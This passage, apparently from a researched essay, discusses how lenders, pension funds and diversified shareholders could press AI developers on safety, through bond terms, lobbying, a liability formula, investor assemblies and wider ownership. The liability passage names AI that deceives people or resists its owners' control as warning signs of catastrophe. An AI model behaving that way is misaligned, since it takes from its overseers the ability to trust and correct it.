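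Lenders have a reason to be more cautious than shareholders. Someone owed $100 million gets $100 million back whether the borrower doubles in value or only survives, but may lose most of it if the borrower fails. According to Dallas (2026), in *Members' Debrief*, Becht, Bolton and Roell argue for this reason that creditors should have more influence over banks, for example by letting deposit insurers nominate directors. But a lender's caution lasts only as long as the loan, so the holder of a five-year bond has little financial reason to worry about a disaster in year ten.

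Lenders could buy bonds whose interest rate rises if the borrower breaks a safety promise. The Italian power company Enel sold similar bonds tied to its emissions, and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point after it missed a target for 2023. On a $10 billion bond, the same penalty would cost an AI developer $25 million a year. That might be enough to make the developer pay for outside testing, but it would not persuade Anthropic to accept a six-week delay, which would cost its shareholders about $20 billion by the earlier estimate.

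There seems to be no public case so far of a lender asking an AI developer for safety terms. Any lender that did would have to compete with others that didn't. Berk and van Binsbergen expect that refusing to fund profitable projects will have little effect, because many other investors will step in. Bond index funds can't easily refuse, since they buy whatever enters the index. The largest lenders would have more influence if they agreed on common terms, but they might face the same antitrust accusations as the shareholders in the coal case.

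Refusing to invest matters more when a company is young and has few backers. One person declined Anthropic's invitation to invest when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk from AI. Some people think such refusals are too small to matter. Others reply that early support from people worried about safety helped Anthropic recruit staff, and that investors will find it harder to criticise the company later. Pension funds that invest through venture capital funds would have to put safety conditions in their contracts with those funds.

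Berk and van Binsbergen see more promise in paying for useful projects that would otherwise lose money. Suppose a laboratory that tests AI models costs $1 billion and will earn back only $800 million. Ordinary investors would refuse to fund it, but it could be built if a diversified owner covered the $200 million loss. For someone who owns 1% of a $150 trillion market, covering that loss would be worthwhile if the laboratory lowered the chance of the market losing all its value by more than 0.013 percentage points. Paying for testing also avoids displacement, since no developer has to give up work that a rival could take over.

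### Asking governments for rules

When investors press one company, careless rivals gain an advantage. A law that binds every developer removes much of that advantage. Tröger (2026), in *Systematic Stewardship on the Waterbed*, makes this argument about climate change. In Tröger's model, companies that investors leave alone take business from those under pressure, and total emissions can stay the same or rise. Dallas thinks the model leaves out some of what happens in practice, but accepts the basic warning about relying on investors alone.

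Diversified owners could gain enough from a safety law to justify a lot of lobbying. Suppose a law would cost AI companies $300 billion and lower the chance of a total loss by one percentage point. It would save diversified owners an expected $1.5 trillion, leaving them $1.2 trillion better off after the cost. An owner of 1% of the market would gain $12 billion, so a $20 million campaign would pay for itself if it made the law 0.17 percentage points more likely to pass. A pension fund with $15 billion would gain $120 million. If it hired five lobbyists at $300,000 each, they would need to make the law 1.25 points more likely to pass to cover their cost.

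A law stops developers from undercutting each other on safety, but it doesn't solve free-riding among the investors who want it.

One law that owners could support would make developers pay more for accidents that resemble the start of a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed setting damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident, such as an AI that improves itself, deceives people or resists its owners' control. With M = $1 billion, F = 2 and three warning signs, a $5 billion accident would cost the developer (1 + 5) × 2³ = $48 billion. Developers might have to carry insurance to cover such sums. Nobody could collect damages after extinction, so the formula works only if smaller accidents come first.

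Few funds are equipped for this kind of work. Jon Lukomnik, who once oversaw investments for New York City's pension systems, discussed economy-wide risks with European investors who together manage well over $2 trillion. Several wanted to go beyond asking for better disclosure and take positions on policy. But Lukomnik notes that their stewardship staff are often outmatched in politics, and asks whether funds should hire professional lobbyists. Asset owners rarely hire them, while some fund managers lobby, usually for their own commercial interests.

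Pension funds have a political advantage because they can speak for thousands or even millions of members whose retirement depends on the economy. They could also write policy work into their contracts with managers. Two stewardship professionals at different firms separately suggested this to Lukomnik. He infers that clients already ask for such work informally and that executives refuse because the contracts don't mention it.

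Investors have done little on AI policy so far. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams reported that investors were nearly absent from the 2026 UN dialogue on AI governance. They want investors to give governments evidence of where AI is causing financial harm. Investors are well placed to do this for fraud or job losses, but evidence from company accounts arrives after the damage. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

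National governments may matter more than the UN. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and it opposes centralised governance by the UN. A US law could therefore cover most of the world's largest AI systems, though developers elsewhere might take over some of the work.

AI companies can also lobby against a law that would cost them money. Their shareholders pay for this lobbying, so a universal owner that campaigned for the law might be funding both sides.

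### What savers want besides returns

Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that making policy was a job for governments, and has described maximizing returns as a fund manager's only responsibility. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) reply in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* that savers care about more than returns.

The economist Milton Friedman accepted that shareholders care about more than money, but thought companies should still maximize profit and let shareholders give the money to causes they choose. Hart and Zingales showed that this works only if a company's profits are separate from the harm it does. Preventing pollution is usually cheaper than cleaning it up, so shareholders who care about pollution may be better off with a cleaner company and a smaller dividend. Hart and Zingales therefore argue that companies should maximize their shareholders' welfare,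 which includes more than the market value of their shares.

Extinction is the extreme case, because no donation could reverse it. If a developer earned an extra $50 billion by skipping safety work, its shareholders could not restore the lost safety even by giving away the full amount. A fund that followed Hart and Zingales would count its members' lives as well as their savings. In the earlier example, counting lives multiplied the acceptable safety cost by eleven. US law makes it difficult for private employers' pension plans to take this approach.

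Hart and colleagues also doubt that managers can avoid value judgments by aiming only for returns. The Big Three voted the same way on 31% of about a hundred environmental and social proposals at large US companies between 2021 and 2023. Vanguard opposed 72% of the proposals and State Street 28%, though both say they seek long-term value for their clients.

### Letting savers decide

The Big Three have responded with pass-through voting, which lets clients choose how the manager votes their shares. Take-up has been much higher among institutions than among individuals. By December 2025, BlackRock had opened its scheme to clients with more than $3.7 trillion in index funds, and almost a quarter of its institutional clients were using it, according to Altiorem's *Fragmentation of shareholder power*. At Vanguard, only 2% of the individual investors who were offered a choice made one. Of those,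 40% chose to leave the decision to Vanguard, so about 1.2% of the people offered the scheme chose another option.

Hart and colleagues attribute this to rational apathy. A saver with shares in 500 companies would need many hours to study their proposals and has almost no chance of changing the result of a vote. In addition, a saver worried about AI catastrophe can act on that concern only if one of the ready-made policies covers it.

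Higher take-up might even weaken oversight. Altiorem summarises a model in which managers stop monitoring companies once their clients control the votes, and each client has too little at stake to do the monitoring instead.

Hart and colleagues instead propose paying a randomly selected group of a fund's investors to hear from experts and then decide how the fund should vote. They would hold these assemblies for a fund or fund manager, partly because an assembly for a single company would overlook effects on other companies. An assembly for a broad fund could therefore consider the same losses as a universal owner, as well as its members' other reasons for wanting to survive.

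In *Investor Democracy*, Bauer, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the pension fund for Dutch retail workers. Forty-nine randomly selected members spent three days learning about and discussing sustainable investing. Support for expanding sustainable investing rose from 23.8% to 62.8%, and the proportion with no opinion fell from 66.7% to 16.3%. The members were no more willing to give up returns than before, but more of them judged investments by their likely results and fewer relied on fixed principles.

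One of their recommendations was to lend more to projects with social or environmental goals. The board put this to a binding vote of the whole membership, and 13,619 people took part. They could choose to stop such investments, keep them at about 1% of the portfolio or raise them to between 2% and 5%. According to IPE, the fund warned them that each 1% was equivalent to about $3 per saver per month. Bauer and colleagues report that 47.9% wanted to expand the investments and 15.6% wanted to stop them. IPE puts support for expansion at about 42%, possibly because it counts people with no opinion. The board agreed to raise the investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion.

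An earlier vote, held at a Dutch fund in 2018, had a similar result. According to Mirova's *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, 67.9% of voters wanted the fund to press companies on more of the UN's development goals, and 10.8% were opposed.

Many savers will evidently accept a modest cost to help others, and they might accept one for their own safety. In the earlier example, a $50 billion measure would mean a one-time cost of about $5 for someone with $15,000 in a global index fund. But only about 1% of Detailhandel's members voted, and those who did may care more about social goals than those who didn't. Dallas questions whether other funds could afford the process, and suspects that experts briefing savers in Texas might present the subject very differently from those in the Netherlands. An assembly on AI would also have to choose among experts who disagree widely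 about the danger.

Nest in Britain was also holding a member assembly, and the Dutch fund PFZW was considering a more democratic approach, according to ESG Guide.

### Spreading the ownership of AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that far more people own shares in AI developers. In his 2025 model, Open Global Investment, companies would develop AGI under government safety rules and stronger corporate governance, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom considers this more practical than a secret national project or an international laboratory because it relies on existing companies and property laws.

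Wider ownership would make founders more cautious if they swapped most of their shares for a global index fund, but it could make some new owners less cautious. A foreign government that owned no AI shares would support any measure that reduced the risk of catastrophe, whatever it cost the developer. If it bought shares, it would bear part of that cost and might oppose the most expensive measures.

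Shared ownership could also reduce rivalry between countries. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth $100 billion. If investors in one country own 20% of the other's developer, they receive $20 billion even if their own developer loses, so winning is worth only $80 billion more than losing. This weakens the motive to race but leaves most of it. If the new shares carried as few rights as Anthropic's, their holders would have little direct influence over safety, which is one reason the proposal depends on better governance and regulation.

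Critics object to the windfall for founders and early investors, whom some blame for making the world more dangerous. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, each co-founder's stake was worth about $25 billion. If the company's value rose tenfold, each would gain about $220 billion, while a saver with $15,000 spread across the world's listed companies would gain about $1,600 and someone with no savings would gain nothing. Defenders of the proposal reply that governments could tax the largest gains, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Taxes close to 100% would be incompatible with the proposal, because investors need to trust that they can keep most of their returns.

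Another worry is that the new investors' money would speed up AI development. The investors could avoid this by buying only existing shares. Buying these would help a developer little, for the same reason that selling them does it little harm.

Giving the public a financial interest in weaker rules is harder to avoid. If AI companies made up a third of every pension, a safety law that cut the companies' value by 10% would reduce those pensions by 3.3%, not counting any benefit from the law. Politicians might then hesitate to pass it, even though people without pensions would have just as much to lose in a catastrophe.
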